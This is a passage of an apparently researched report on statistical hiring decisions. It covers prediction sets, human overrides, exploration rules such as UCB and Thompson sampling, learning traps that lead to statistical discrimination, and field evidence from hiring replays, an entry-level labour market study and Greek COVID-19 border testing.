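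Restricting people to the options in a prediction set can also cause errors. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, point out that someone who would have been right alone can be wrong because the set leaves out the right answer. They propose a way to limit how often this happens, but find a trade-off between stricter limits and accuracy.

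Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied the restriction to a game in which 1,600 people tried to contain a wildfire. An AI agent rated each possible move, and players could choose only among the moves rated close to the best. They scored about 30% higher than players without help and over 2% higher than the agent playing alone. A firm could similarly let a recruiter choose 50 people from the 75 with the highest scores. That would help only if the recruiter knew something useful that the model didn't.

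The experiment closest to recruiting is in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Two hundred of its 600 participants read short biographies and picked each person's occupation from a list of ten. Conformal sets raised the odds of a right answer by 46% for women's biographies and 63% for men's. When the researchers adjusted the sets to contain the right answer equally often for both sexes, which many in the field regard as the fair standard, the gains became more unequal, at 91% for women and 44% for men. Equal coverage requires longer sets for the group the model classifies less accurately, and longer sets help people less. Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the sets equally long instead.

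In all the labelling tasks, a careful person can find the answer by looking, but a recruiter can't see the result of a future interview, and most of the uncertainty about it comes from chance. An interview also has only two possible outcomes, so a set of likely outcomes can rule out little. These experiments show that people can use a model's uncertainty, but they are weak evidence that recruiters would choose better with an interval beside each score.

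Asking people whether they like a display is a poor substitute for testing their decisions. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), 42 nurses rated plots of calibrated intervals as clear, trustworthy and useful, and the recruiters in the focus group on uncertain ranks liked the general idea. But participants in the image-labelling trial offered on average $1.70 to $1.84 to keep displays for another round that had earned them only $0.86 to $0.98 extra.

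### Overruling the score

When a recruiter can overrule the score, the firm needs to know whether she does it well. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that statistical models usually match or beat experts in direct comparisons, although many people expect an expert who has met the candidate to know things a model can't capture.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found a similar pattern in hiring. They linked managers' exceptions to a job test's recommendations with shorter stays by employees. Roy and colleagues cite this result as a reason to decide carefully who may make exceptions. If the managers had spotted something useful that the test missed, the people they favoured should have stayed at least as long. But length of stay is only one measure, and a manager may prefer an excellent worker who soon leaves.

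A firm can test its own recruiters by having them mark each résumé as strong or weak before they see the score, then checking whether the marks predict whom it hires among interviewed people with the same score. Suppose 200 interviewed people scored around 0.20, and recruiters marked 100 of them strong and 100 weak. If the firm hired 28 of the strong group and 12 of the weak group, the marks add information, since a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 200 times. Replacing someone marked weak with someone marked strong would then gain $2,400 on average. If the firm hired 20 from each group, the marks add nothing, and recruiters should not use them to overrule the score.

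The recruiter has to mark the résumé before she sees the score, because the score can change her judgement, an effect called anchoring. In a résumé-screening experiment, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025, *No Thoughts Just AI*) found that biased recommendations from a language model changed reviewers' decisions. Bad advice can make people less accurate than no advice. On the hardest distorted images in the labelling trial, people who saw the model's single guess were right 41% of the time, compared with 52% for people who saw no prediction.

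Adding a persuasive explanation to an AI's prediction doesn't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, though some may have been lucky. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation and lower among those who read one written to persuade.

### Sending uncertain cases for review

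A firm can also use the score alone to decide clear cases and send uncertain ones to a person. A review is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. In a round with places to spare, a review is more likely to change the decision for B, whose interval runs from 0.05 to 0.22, than for A, whose interval lies well above break-even.

A system that referred candidates based on outcome uncertainty would choose different people. Outcome uncertainty is highest at a probability of 0.50, so the system would start with the 50 strongest candidates in the calibration table, who are at 0.40 and whom the firm should interview anyway.

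*CreateScore* (Roy, 2026) tested a referral rule on synthetic data-science CVs. The system judged each CV on five criteria, such as experience with cloud platforms. A small language model handled the criteria that looked clear, and a larger model handled the rest. A separate statistical model, whose assumptions Roy set by hand, estimated how uncertain each decision was. On 61 test CVs, the small model settled 237 of the 305 decisions, which cut token use, and so computing cost, by 65%.

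The rule saved money but did no better than chance at finding errors. The small model disagreed with the larger one on 11 of the 68 referred decisions (16.2%) and on 46 of the 237 it kept (19.4%). Referring 68 decisions at random would have caught about 13 disagreements. Roy concludes that the uncertainty signal "requires improvement". One likely reason is that the signal measured how ambiguous a CV looked under the hand-set assumptions, not how often the small model was wrong. Nobody checked the larger model's answers against human judgements or interview results, so a disagreement was not necessarily the small model's error.

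Roy could detect the failure only because the larger model also judged the decisions that the small model kept, and disagreed with 46 of them. A firm that reviews only referred cases would never see such disagreements. It should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the settled cases, without telling them which cases those are.

Even a good referral rule helps only if the reviewer can tell stronger applicants from weaker ones. Suppose 100 applicants score 0.10, but half have a true chance of 0.16 and half have 0.04. Interviewing all of them breaks even. A reviewer who sorts 70% of each half correctly would pass 35 of the better applicants and 15 of the weaker ones. Their average chance would be 0.124, and interviewing them would gain the firm $18,000, or $180 per application reviewed. If the reviewer sorted at random, the firm would gain nothing and still have to pay for the reviewer's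 time.

A reviewer who only rereads the same résumé may not judge an uncertain case better than the model. In the first trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people without help did worst on the cases for which the model produced the longest prediction sets, so people and models tended to struggle with the same cases. Referring such a case to a reviewer may only replace the model's error with a person's. The reviewer is more likely to improve the decision with new evidence, such as a work test or a call to a former employer.

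## Choosing some candidates in order to learn

A firm with a best-guess policy always interviews the people with the highest estimates, so it collects results only for backgrounds it already rates highly.

### How a best-guess policy gets stuck

Suppose people from a new trade have a true hire rate of 0.20, and the firm has plenty of other applicants whose rate it knows to be 0.15. It interviews ten people from the trade. It hires none of them 11% of the time and one of them 27% of the time. So in 38% of cases the trade's record is 0.10 or worse, and the firm goes back to the applicants at 0.15. Because it interviews nobody else from the trade, no new result can correct the record. The firm then loses an average of 0.05 hires, worth $750, on every later interview that could have gone to someone from the trade.

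The trade isn't safe in the other 62% of cases either. If the firm hires two of the first ten people, there is a 41% chance that it will reject the next four, which would lower the record to two in 14, or 0.143.

Mistakes in the other direction tend to correct themselves. If the trade's true rate were 0.10, the firm would still hire two or more of the first ten 26% of the time and overrate the trade. But it would then interview more people from the trade, and their results would pull the record down.

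Shrinkage makes the trap more likely. With the 40 imaginary interviews that the firm added to B's record, three hires in ten interviews become an estimate of 0.14. The new trade therefore needs four hires in ten to beat 0.15, and it falls short 88% of the time. The adjusted estimate is still the right one for filling a single place, but a firm that relies on it in every round will miss most of the trades that are better than their first results suggest.

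### A labour market that stops learning

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows how a whole labour market can fall into this trap. In its model, firms take turns hiring one worker each, and every firm knows how skilled all the earlier hires turned out to be. A worker's skill is a weighted sum of their recorded characteristics, plus luck. The firms don't know the weights, so they estimate them separately for a majority and a minority group, since the same exam mark or reference letter can mean different things in each. The two groups are in fact identical, and no firm is prejudiced. Each firm hires the candidate with the highest estimated skill.

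If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, the firms underrate the whole group. Whether the firms correct this mistake depends on how many majority candidates each minority candidate competes with. Suppose true skill averages 3 with an SD of 2 in both groups, and the firms estimate each minority candidate's skill at half its true value. A minority candidate competing with one majority candidate will still look better in 25% of rounds, and each hire improves the firms' estimate. If there are ten majority candidates, the minority candidate will look best in only about one round in 1,400.

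Komiyama and Noda prove both parts of this. When each round has one candidate from each group, the total loss grows only with the square root of the number of hires, *N*, so the average loss per hire shrinks toward zero. When each round has one minority candidate and slightly more than log₂ *N* majority candidates, the chance that no firm ever hires from the minority again does not vanish as *N* grows. For 1,000 hires, log₂ *N* is about ten. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey, groups this result with other models of a "learning trap".

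They study two remedies. In the first, the government pays firms a subsidy for hiring people whose skill is uncertain, and the payment shrinks as data accumulate. In simulations, a version that ends the payments once firms have enough data about the group cost far less and led to slightly better hires.

The second is the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League introduced to make teams interview ethnic-minority candidates for head coaching jobs. In the model, each firm interviews two finalists and must include one from each group. Interviews reveal information that applications don't, so a minority finalist can win the job despite a low estimate. This breaks the trap if interviews are informative enough. But when the majority group is much larger, its second-best candidate is usually stronger than the best minority candidate, so every firm loses a little for as long as the rule lasts.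 In simulations of 1,000 hires, firms lost more under a permanent rule than with no rule. Ending the rule after 100 hires reduced the loss and still made hiring fairer.

The model understates how attractive exploration often is to employers, because each firm in it hires only once and only other firms benefit from what it learns. An employer that fills 50 interview places every round can use its results in later rounds. The groups in the model are also identical, so fairness and efficiency go together. Komiyama and Noda acknowledge that they would often conflict if the groups differed.

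### People and language models in the same kind of game

*Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) tested whether people can form inaccurate stereotypes through their own choices, without any existing prejudice. Over two experiments, 2,404 online participants played a game about starting a business in a fictional city. In the main version, they chose a helper from one of four invented groups in each of 40 rounds, and earned a cent if the helper succeeded. Helpers from every group succeeded 90% of the time.

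Participants who made their own choices picked one group about half the time. In the first experiment, they rated their best group 44 points out of 100 above their worst, compared with 17 points among participants whose helpers the computer assigned evenly. In the second, larger experiment, the gaps were 32 and 22 points. Some gap is inevitable, because a few results per group will differ by chance. Participants who only watched the choices and results of someone who had chosen freely had a gap of 35 points. The uneven sample of results therefore seems to produce the false differences, whether or not people feel in control of the choices.

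These participants lost no money by sticking to one group, since all four paid the same. In a real labour market, this would harm the neglected groups. Bai and colleagues also simulated the game with Thompson sampling, a well-known exploration method, which produced the same false impressions. A method designed to collect the most rewards explores only until it finds a good option, so it doesn't estimate every group accurately.

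Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a similar game in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. Over 40 rounds, the models assigned members of invented groups to different kinds of job and learned the results as they went. All groups were again equally likely to succeed. On an index of how concentrated each group became in particular jobs, random assignment scored 0.25, people 0.84, and leading models 1.39 on average. Newer and larger models tended to do worse, perhaps because they draw firmer conclusions from early results.

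The main version had a success rate of 90%, far above the hire rate in most interviews. When Wu and colleagues cut the rate to 10%, early successes became rare and the models explored more. For example, Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when it answered immediately but 0.31 when it reasoned step by step first. However, with more realistic rates of 6% to 87%, depending on the job, GPT-4o still scored 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

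The models also did badly when the groups differed. Each of the four groups was best at one kind of job, with a 90% success rate compared with 75% to 85% for the other groups. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26% of the time, about as often as random guessing would, and they did no better after 80 rounds.

Telling the models to be fair reduced the concentration somewhat. Adding a reward for diversity to the stated goal worked much better and brought almost every model below the random score. Employers have reason to be careful with this fix, because Wu and colleagues found that rewarding diversity can lower the overall success rate when groups differ. Giving the models relevant facts about each person, such as age and education in a refugee resettlement task, also helped.

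### Learning the wrong weights

A statistical model can stop improving even if it keeps getting new results to learn from. Revelas and colleagues give the example of an insurer that always investigates the claim it thinks is most likely to be fraudulent. Each claim has two characteristics, measured from 0 to 1, and the chance of fraud rises with their weighted sum. The true weights are 1 and 1, but the insurer initially believes they are 2 and 1.

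Under either belief, the claims most likely to be fraudulent have the maximum of 1 on both characteristics, so the insurer investigates only those. The insurer can learn from the results that the weights add up to 2, but not how the 2 is split between them. Its estimates end up near 1.5 and 0.5. It therefore puts the chance of fraud at 82% for a claim with only the first characteristic and 62% for one with only the second, when the true figure for both is 73%. Investigating more claims of the same kind will never correct these errors.

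This is a worked example backed by simulations, not a proof that the likeliest-first rule always fails. Revelas and colleagues conjecture that a rule learns the right weights if the cases it selects vary enough for the data to separate the effects of the characteristics. Their randomised rule, which weights the draw by predicted probability, provides that variety.

If the 1,000 applicants match the people in the calibration table and the firm fills all 50 places using the randomised rule, it would make about 9.5 hires a round instead of 20 and lose about $157,000. Using the rule for only five places would cost about $16,000 a round.

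### Three ways to fill the last place

Suppose A already has a place and B, D and E are competing for the last one. The firm has hired 26 of 160 people from D's trade and two of ten from B's, while E's trade is new to the firm. The table uses shrunken estimates.

| Candidate | Past record | Estimate | SD of the estimate | Estimate plus one SD | Estimate plus two SDs | Chance under Thompson sampling |
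|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 of 160 | 0.150 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.200 | 63% |
| B | 2 of 10 | 0.120 | 0.046 | 0.166 | 0.211 | 24% |
| E | none | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.147 | 0.194 | 13% |

The best-guess policy chooses D. The simplest way to explore is to set aside a **random share** of decisions. The firm might follow its estimates 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the three candidates at random. D then gets the place 93% of the time, and B and E get it about 3% of the time each. On average, this loses 0.0027 hires, worth $40. The firm also knows every candidate's chance of selection, which it needs for the reweighting method described earlier. However, the random draw ignores what the firm already knows, so it is as likely to pick someone the firm has little left to learn about as someone it knows nothing about.

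An **upper confidence bound (UCB)** rule directs exploration to the candidates with uncertain estimates. It adds an exploration bonus to each estimate and picks the highest total:

index = estimate + *c* × SD of the estimate.

With *c* = 1, D still ranks first. With *c* = 2, B ranks first at 0.211, and the firm gives up 0.03 hires, or $450. The bonus also helps with the trap described above. A record of one hire in ten has an SD of about 0.095, so a bonus of one SD raises the trade from 0.10 to 0.195. That is above 0.15, so the firm interviews an eleventh person.

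**Thompson sampling**, which dates from 1933, explores by chance but favours the candidates most likely to be the best. The firm goes through these steps:

1. Describe what it believes about each trade's hire rate as a spread of plausible values. With the 40 imaginary interviews, this is a beta distribution with parameters (hires + 4, rejections + 36), or (6, 44) for B.
2. Draw one value at random from each spread, such as 0.14 for D, 0.17 for B and 0.09 for E.
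3. Interview the candidate with the highest draw, in this case B.
4. Add the result to that trade's record and repeat.

Each candidate's chance of getting the place equals the probability, given the firm's current evidence, that their trade has the highest hire rate. B gets it about a quarter of the time, and the average cost is about $210. The firm can estimate these chances by repeating the draws many times, whereas under a UCB rule everyone's chance is either 0 or 1.

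Thompson sampling is less useful to a firm that wants accurate probabilities for weak candidates. In another simulation by Revelas and colleagues, an insurer divided claims into 50 groups and used the method for 1,000 investigations. The estimated fraud rates soon became accurate for the groups with the most fraud but remained wrong for those with little, because the insurer rarely investigated them. This is a minor problem for a firm that only wants the best 50 people.

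### How large the bonus should be

In the table, B overtakes D when *c* reaches about 1.5, so the size of the bonus decides who gets the interview. A well-known formula, published by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer in 2002, sets the bonus at

√(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of past results for the option and *t* is the total number of results. With 170 results in total, the bonus is 0.25 for D and 1.01 for B, and E goes first because the firm has never tried his trade. A bonus above 1 is larger than any probability could be. The formula protects against the worst case for any payoffs between 0 and 1, and it explores far too much when the firm already knows that most trades have a hire rate between 0.03 and 0.21.

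When a model scores applicants on many characteristics, the bonus depends on how unusual the whole combination is. Komiyama and Noda use

index = **x**′**θ̂** + β × √(**x**′**V**⁻¹**x**),

where **x** lists the candidate's characteristics, **θ̂** holds the estimated weights, **V** summarises the characteristics of the people hired so far, and β sets the size of the bonus. If the only characteristic is membership of a group with *n* past hires, the square root is about 1/√*n*, so four times as many cases halve the bonus. In theory, β should grow with the number of characteristics and slowly with the number of decisions. But Komiyama and Noda note that the usual formula for β makes the bonus unnecessarily large in most cases.

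A firm can choose *c* by simulation. It invents trades with hire rates drawn from the spread it has estimated, then runs the rule on them with different values of *c*, each time for as many rounds as it expects to hire. It keeps the value that produces the most hires. Unlike the standard formulas, this accounts for the firm's own horizon.

### Filling many places before any results arrive

The textbook rules assume that each result arrives before the next choice, but the firm fills 50 places at once. Under UCB with *c* = 2, every applicant from B's trade would rank above every applicant from D's, so the firm might use 30 interviews to learn what it could learn from ten.

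The firm can avoid this by updating the uncertainty, but not the estimate, each time it gives out a place. It knows that another interview will make its estimate for B's trade more precise, even though it doesn't know the result. After 15 places, B's index falls from 0.211 to 0.200, just below D's, so the next place goes to D's trade. The firm can count interviews from earlier rounds in the same way while it waits for their results.

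Thompson sampling spreads the places without this adjustment, as long as the firm makes new draws for each place. Of 20 places shared among the three trades, about five would go to B's trade. If the firm drew only once per trade for the whole round, all 20 would go to the same trade.

Exploring is less valuable when results take a long time to arrive. If the firm runs ten rounds a year and judges a hire by performance after 12 months, it will fill 500 places before it sees the first result. The interview result is a narrower measure, but it is available within weeks.

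### When to stop

The bonus in a UCB rule shrinks as results come in, but it never reaches zero. Komiyama and Noda end it when it falls below a threshold, which they set in proportion to the SD of predicted skill among candidates. By then, some members of an underrated group will have strong enough characteristics to be hired without it, and their results will keep correcting the estimate. If the threshold is too low, the subsidy lasts too long, and if it is too high, the subsidy ends before firms have learned enough. In Komiyama and Noda's formulas, the upper bound on the total subsidy is lowest at a threshold of about 1.15 SDs, and they use 1 SD in their simulations.

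The scores in the calibration table have an SD of about 0.095, and B's two-SD bonus is 0.091. By this test, the firm could already drop the bonus if scores within B's trade varied as much as scores in the table. It should keep the bonus if the model has little information about these applicants beyond their trade, because then they all get nearly the same low score. The firm may also want to start exploring again if the trade changes, for example by introducing a new training course.

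### Reasons not to explore

Some researchers think that deliberate exploration is often unnecessary. Komiyama and Noda cite Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2020), who show that a best-guess policy can learn everything it needs if applicants are varied enough. The policy still chooses unusually strong people from an underrated group, and their results correct the estimate. Komiyama and Noda's first theorem supports this for the case with one candidate from each group.

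The argument is weaker for a firm that interviews one applicant in 20. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants come from a trade whose scores are half what they should be, and the applicants otherwise match the calibration table. The trade's five strongest people have a true chance of 0.40 but score 0.20. Another 45 applicants score 0.40 and get interviews, which leaves five interviews for the 185 people who score 0.20. The firm would interview one of the trade's five strongest people about once every seven rounds, and the scoring error would cost it about $14,600 a round. A lender that approves 80% of applicants would learn much faster, because it would approve many people from a group it underrates.

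A firm that will hire for only a few more rounds may also have too little time to use what it learns. Suppose the firm knows that D's trade has a hire rate of 0.15. There is about a 24% chance that B's trade has a higher rate, and knowing B's rate exactly would gain the firm 0.0079 hires, or $118, for each later place. Each interview with someone like B costs $450 in lost hires, so forty would cost $18,000, which the firm would recover only after about 150 later places that could go to B's trade. It could reduce the cost by stopping early if the first results were bad. The earlier trial of B against C looked cheaper because it used B's unshrunken estimate.

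The firm may also lose the benefit to its rivals. The economist Marko Terviö argues that industries discover too little new talent because competitors can bid for workers as soon as they prove themselves. The employer that took the risk then has to raise their pay or lose them, so employers prefer workers with a known, mediocre record. If a rival poaches a good recruit from B's trade, the firm loses the worker but still knows that the trade is worth interviewing. But other firms could copy its choices, and this shared benefit is the economic case for the subsidy that Komiyama and Noda propose.

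Finally, the formula for many characteristics gives a bonus to any combination that is rare in the record, even if it has nothing to do with the job. Suppose the model includes a yes-or-no entry for a falconry certificate. If no past hire had one, the entry alone can add a bonus about ten times as large as that for a characteristic the firm has seen 99 times. Applicants who discovered this could pad their résumés with odd hobbies. The firm can avoid the problem by deciding beforehand to give bonuses only for characteristics with a plausible link to the work, such as trade or type of training.

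## What exploration has done in hiring, lending, audits and border tests

So far the arguments for exploration have relied on worked examples, proofs and simulations. Few studies have used real applicants, travellers or taxpayers, and the most detailed one in hiring replays old records.

### A replay of 88,666 job applications

Li and colleagues asked whom two scoring rules would have interviewed at their Fortune 500 company, where recruiters reject 95% of applicants after reading their résumés. They trained both rules on the 48,719 applications from 2016 and 2017, of which the company had interviewed 2,617. They then replayed the 39,947 applications that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019:

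1. Fit a model that predicts a hire from 106 facts about an applicant and the job, using only people who had interviews.
2. Score the next 100 applicants. The best-guess rule ranks them by predicted chance of a hire. The UCB rule adds a bonus of 1.96 times a measure of how unusual the applicant is, which gives roughly the top of a 95% interval.
3. Select as many people as the recruiters did, which was about six per 100.
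4. Add the results to the rule's own record, refit the model and move on to the next 100.

Both rules started with the same estimates, so any difference between them came from the bonus and from how their estimates later changed.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share | Hiring yield | Hires from 50 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% | 5 |
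| Best-guess rule | 4.2% | 41% | 32% | 16 |
| UCB rule | 24.3% | 38% | 27% | 13.5 |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The best-guess rule more than halved their share of interviews, and UCB more than doubled it, although neither rule included a diversity goal. At the example's prices, the recruiters would only break even, while the best-guess rule would gain $165,000 a round and UCB would gain $127,500.

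### How much of the gain to believe

The 32% and 27% are reweighted estimates, because nobody knows how most of the applicants the rules selected would have done at interview. Reweighting can be badly wrong if recruiters act on facts outside the data, so Li and colleagues also compared the rules using only the 2,275 people the company interviewed in the test period. From their figures, the hire rate was about 20% in the quarter ranked highest by UCB and about 18% in the quarter ranked highest by the best-guess rule. For a third model, trained to imitate the recruiters' choices, the top quarter's hire rate was about 10%, no better than that of the interviewed group as a whole.

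This comparison doesn't rely on guesses about missing outcomes, and the scores still do about twice as well as the imitation recruiter. It can't show how the rules would do among applicants recruiters turned away.

The other check uses the random assignment of applications to strict and lenient screeners. Among applicants who would get an interview only from a lenient screener, the company hired 8.5% of those with above-median UCB scores and 6.3% of the rest. For the best-guess scores, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both gaps are in the expected direction, but they are small enough to be due to chance and don't confirm yields near 30%. At the example's prices, the firm would lose $225 per interview even on the higher-scoring group. This is a limited test of the rules, because scoring in the top half is a much lower standard than scoring in the top 6%.

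So the scores probably beat the recruiters by a wide margin, though a doubling of the yield is better supported than a tripling.

The evidence that exploring raised the yield is much weaker. In the reweighted figures, UCB's yield is five points lower than the best-guess rule's, which would cost the example's firm $37,500 a round. In the comparison among interviewed people, UCB's yield is two points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over the 16 months, the best-guess rule's estimated yield seemed to drift down while UCB's held steady, and by the end the two were nearly identical. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them at any stage and saw no sign that either rule had learned during the period.

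Part of the reason may lie in step 4, where a rule could learn an applicant's result only if the recruiters had also interviewed that person. In an example from Li and colleagues, a UCB rule picks 50 theatre majors but the company interviewed only five. The rule would get five results, remain unsure about theatre majors, and give them nearly the same bonus in the next round. If a company actually used UCB to choose whom to interview, the rule would learn faster and the bonuses would shrink sooner. The high share of Black and Hispanic applicants might then rise or fall, depending on how those applicants did at interview. Li and colleagues say that gains in diversity from the bonus alone would not last if the people it brought in turned out to be weaker.

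The weight of 1.96 also came from convention and was not tuned, so a smaller bonus might have kept much of the diversity with less loss.

The model's scores overstate the chance of a hire. To keep it from predicting "rejected" for everyone, Li and colleagues left out most of the rejections and trained it on equal numbers of hired and rejected interviewees. If one interview in ten leads to a hire, a score of 0.50 from such a model corresponds to a chance of about 0.10, and 0.70 to about 0.21. This doesn't matter when the rule only ranks people by their best-guess scores. But an employer that copied the method would have to convert the scores before using the break-even rule or working out what a bonus costs in dollars. Leaving out rejections also makes the estimates less certain than training on the full record would.

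### Hiding race and sex, and setting a quota

In another version, Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and sex from the UCB model. The share of selected applicants who were Black or Hispanic fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the estimated yield dropped slightly.

The shares of the other applicants changed more, with Asian applicants rising from 43% to 63% of those selected and white applicants falling from 33% to 23%. Asian applicants made up 58% of the pool, so the model that included race gave them smaller bonuses for belonging to a common group. Without race in the data, their bonuses grew because their schools and jobs were less common. The model that included race had also given Asian applicants less credit than others for attending a highly ranked university, which the model without race couldn't do. Removing one trait from the data can therefore change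 the effect of the traits that remain.

Li and colleagues also tested a best-guess rule with a quota, under which the people selected from each batch of 100 had to match the make-up of the applicant pool. Its estimated yield was only about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They blame the small batches, which force the rule to select about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, even when it has no strong candidates from these groups or has several.

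That seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. With about six interviews per batch, the quota reserves roughly one. If the other five still had a yield of 32%, the overall yield would be about 27% even if the company never hired the sixth person. The quota may have changed what the model learned, or the reweighted estimate may be badly off. Either way, the result is poor evidence against quotas in general. A quota applied over a whole year would avoid the batch problem.

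### When applicants improve

Exploring should be most valuable when the applicant pool changes, but the company's pool didn't change much, so Li and colleagues simulated a change. They kept the real applicants but invented their interview results, so that one group's chance of being hired rose steadily through 2018 until the company would hire every member. The other groups' chances stayed the same. In these simulations the rules received a result for everyone they selected, as they would in real use.

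When Black applicants were the improving group, UCB detected the improvement much sooner than the best-guess rule, which selected so few Black applicants that it had little data on them. At first, UCB selected Black applicants mostly because of the bonus. Later, its estimates for the group rose so high that the bonus instead sent some places to people from other groups whose estimates were less certain. By the end, UCB selected almost only Black applicants. The best-guess rule eventually caught up, but had a lower yield until then.

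The advantage was smaller when the improving group was Hispanic, because the best-guess rule already chose more Hispanic applicants. That rule also chose many white and Asian applicants, so it learned about those groups quickly without any bonus. When a rare group got worse instead, UCB sharply cut the group's share but kept selecting a few of its members to check.

The simulations assume that a group improves until every member gets hired. No real group does, so they can't be used to estimate how much an employer would gain. They do show that exploration is useful to employers whose current rule hardly ever picks people from some groups, because it helps them detect changes in those groups.

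### What counts as a good choice

In all these results, a good choice means someone the company hired. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with offers instead of hires, so that candidates who declined an offer would also count as successes. The pattern was similar. The best-guess rule cut the Black and Hispanic share below 2%, and UCB raised it to about 15%.

The researchers wanted to use job performance, but only 296 people in the training data had ratings. They instead checked whether higher scores went with better ratings or promotions among hired workers, using 180 people with ratings and 233 with promotion records. People whom the imitation recruiter scored highly were less likely to get the top rating. For the other models, higher scores mostly went with better results, and a few of these links were statistically significant. Everyone in this check had already passed the recruiters'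 screen and the interviews, so it is weak evidence about the people the recruiters rejected. It does make it less likely that the recruiters were passing over easy hires to find better workers.

### Learning from inconsistent recruiters

Cowgill's experiment on hiring software engineers, mentioned earlier, tested a score on live applicants, with no bonus for uncertainty. The model behind the score was trained on several hundred thousand past applications, covering four years, and used more than a million variables, mostly words on résumés. The training data labeled applicants who had received an offer as successes and everyone else as failures, including people the company had never interviewed. A model trained this way improves on the recruiters only if their choices have been inconsistent enough.

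About 40,000 people applied over roughly a year. About 800 of them had a predicted chance of an offer of at least 10%, a cut-off the company chose partly because it could handle that many extra interviews. A virtual coin toss then decided whether each of the 800 got an automatic interview or went through the usual screening.

Without the automatic interview, recruiters interviewed about half of these applicants. With it, the company interviewed about 30 more in every 100, and most of the rest had already withdrawn. Those 30 extra interviews led to about 11 more offers, so high-scoring applicants whom the recruiters would have rejected passed 37% of the time. Of those who received offers, 87% accepted. At the example's prices, each extra interview would have gained the firm about $3,300.

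With about 400 people in each group, a simple calculation gives a pass rate of 37%, plus or minus about 18 points. That is clearly above break-even, so the company was right to interview these applicants. Their 14% advantage over the applicants whom both the score and the recruiters liked is less certain.

The people hired through the score also added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code. Lines of code are a rough measure of a programmer's work, but the company reviewed all new code and did not reward employees for the number of lines. The gains came mainly from candidates without the usual advantages, such as an elite college degree, a referral or earlier experience.

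Cowgill infers from this that a score can put a negative weight on inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants, if the recruiters had penalised inexperience even more. An employer that inspects only the weights could therefore wrongly conclude that the score hurts these applicants.

Screeners added little when they saw the score. Those who knew the algorithm had picked someone agreed with it on 85% of the applicants who had not withdrawn, compared with 60% among those judging blind. Their ratings predicted who would pass the interview, but added no predictive value once Cowgill took the score into account.

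The link between inconsistency and learning is less well established than the gains. The March 2020 draft has a heading for the role of noise with no results under it and leaves several comparisons blank. Cowgill's publication list (2023) still listed the study as a working paper more than three years later.

If the explanation is right, though, a firm that adopts such a score loses the exploration its recruiters had been doing by accident, because the score applies the same standard to everyone. The next model will train on the score's selections, without the odd choices that made the first model useful. Cowgill notes that deliberate exploration uses each trial more efficiently than human inconsistency does, so the firm would benefit from replacing the accidental trials with planned ones.

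### Giving beginners a first job

For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) hired 952 randomly selected workers on an online job marketplace and gave each a public evaluation, detailed for some and brief for others. These workers were substantially more successful at finding later work than similar workers she didn't hire, and detailed evaluations helped more than brief ones. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the whole market exceeded the experiment's cost.

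Most of the benefits went to people other than the employer who paid for them, as in Terviö's argument about new talent, because every employer on the site can see from a public evaluation that a beginner is good. Pallais argues that employers therefore hire too few beginners unless the beginners can compensate them for the risk.

Beginners could in principle pay for their own trial by working for low wages at first, but *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) reports that few do. In the paper's survey, new freelancers thought employers would take a low price as a sign of low quality, and were also unsure how good they were. The researchers then ran two experiments on a large freelancing platform, one of which randomly varied the wages beginners asked for when applying to 703 jobs.

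### Testing travellers at the Greek border

Exploration has been used in practice on a much larger scale outside hiring. In the summer of 2020, Greece could test only some arriving travellers for COVID-19 and wanted to find as many asymptomatic infections as possible. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues) describes Eva, the system that chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November.

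Travellers filled in a form at least a day ahead, one per household. In August and September about 42,000 forms arrived each day, and Greece tested about 17% of arriving households. Eva worked in a daily cycle:

1. Sort travellers into types by country, region, age and sex, using recent results to decide which distinctions matter, and revise the types every week.
2. Estimate the infection rate of each type, with shrinkage, because infections were rare (around two in 1,000) and some countries sent few people.
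3. Give each type a single index that combines its estimated rate with the uncertainty of that estimate.
4. Share out the tests among the types by index, within the limits on staff and laboratories at each entry point.
5. Add the results, which took one or two days, and start again.

This is close to a UCB rule for many places at once. Eva also accounted for pending tests, so that it didn't keep sending tests to a type for which it would soon have more data. Bastani and colleagues explain that if they had tested only the types with the highest estimates, within days they would have had no recent results for types with moderate rates, and infections in any of those could have surged unnoticed.

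To judge the system, they used reweighting to estimate how many infected travellers other policies would have found with the same number of tests.

| Alternative policy | Eva's finds relative to it, August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at random | 1.85 times | 1.36 times |
| Testing by the home country's cases per head | 1.45 times | 1.09 times |
| Testing by its deaths per head | 1.37 times | 1.13 times |
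| Testing by its share of positive tests | 1.25 times | 1.14 times |

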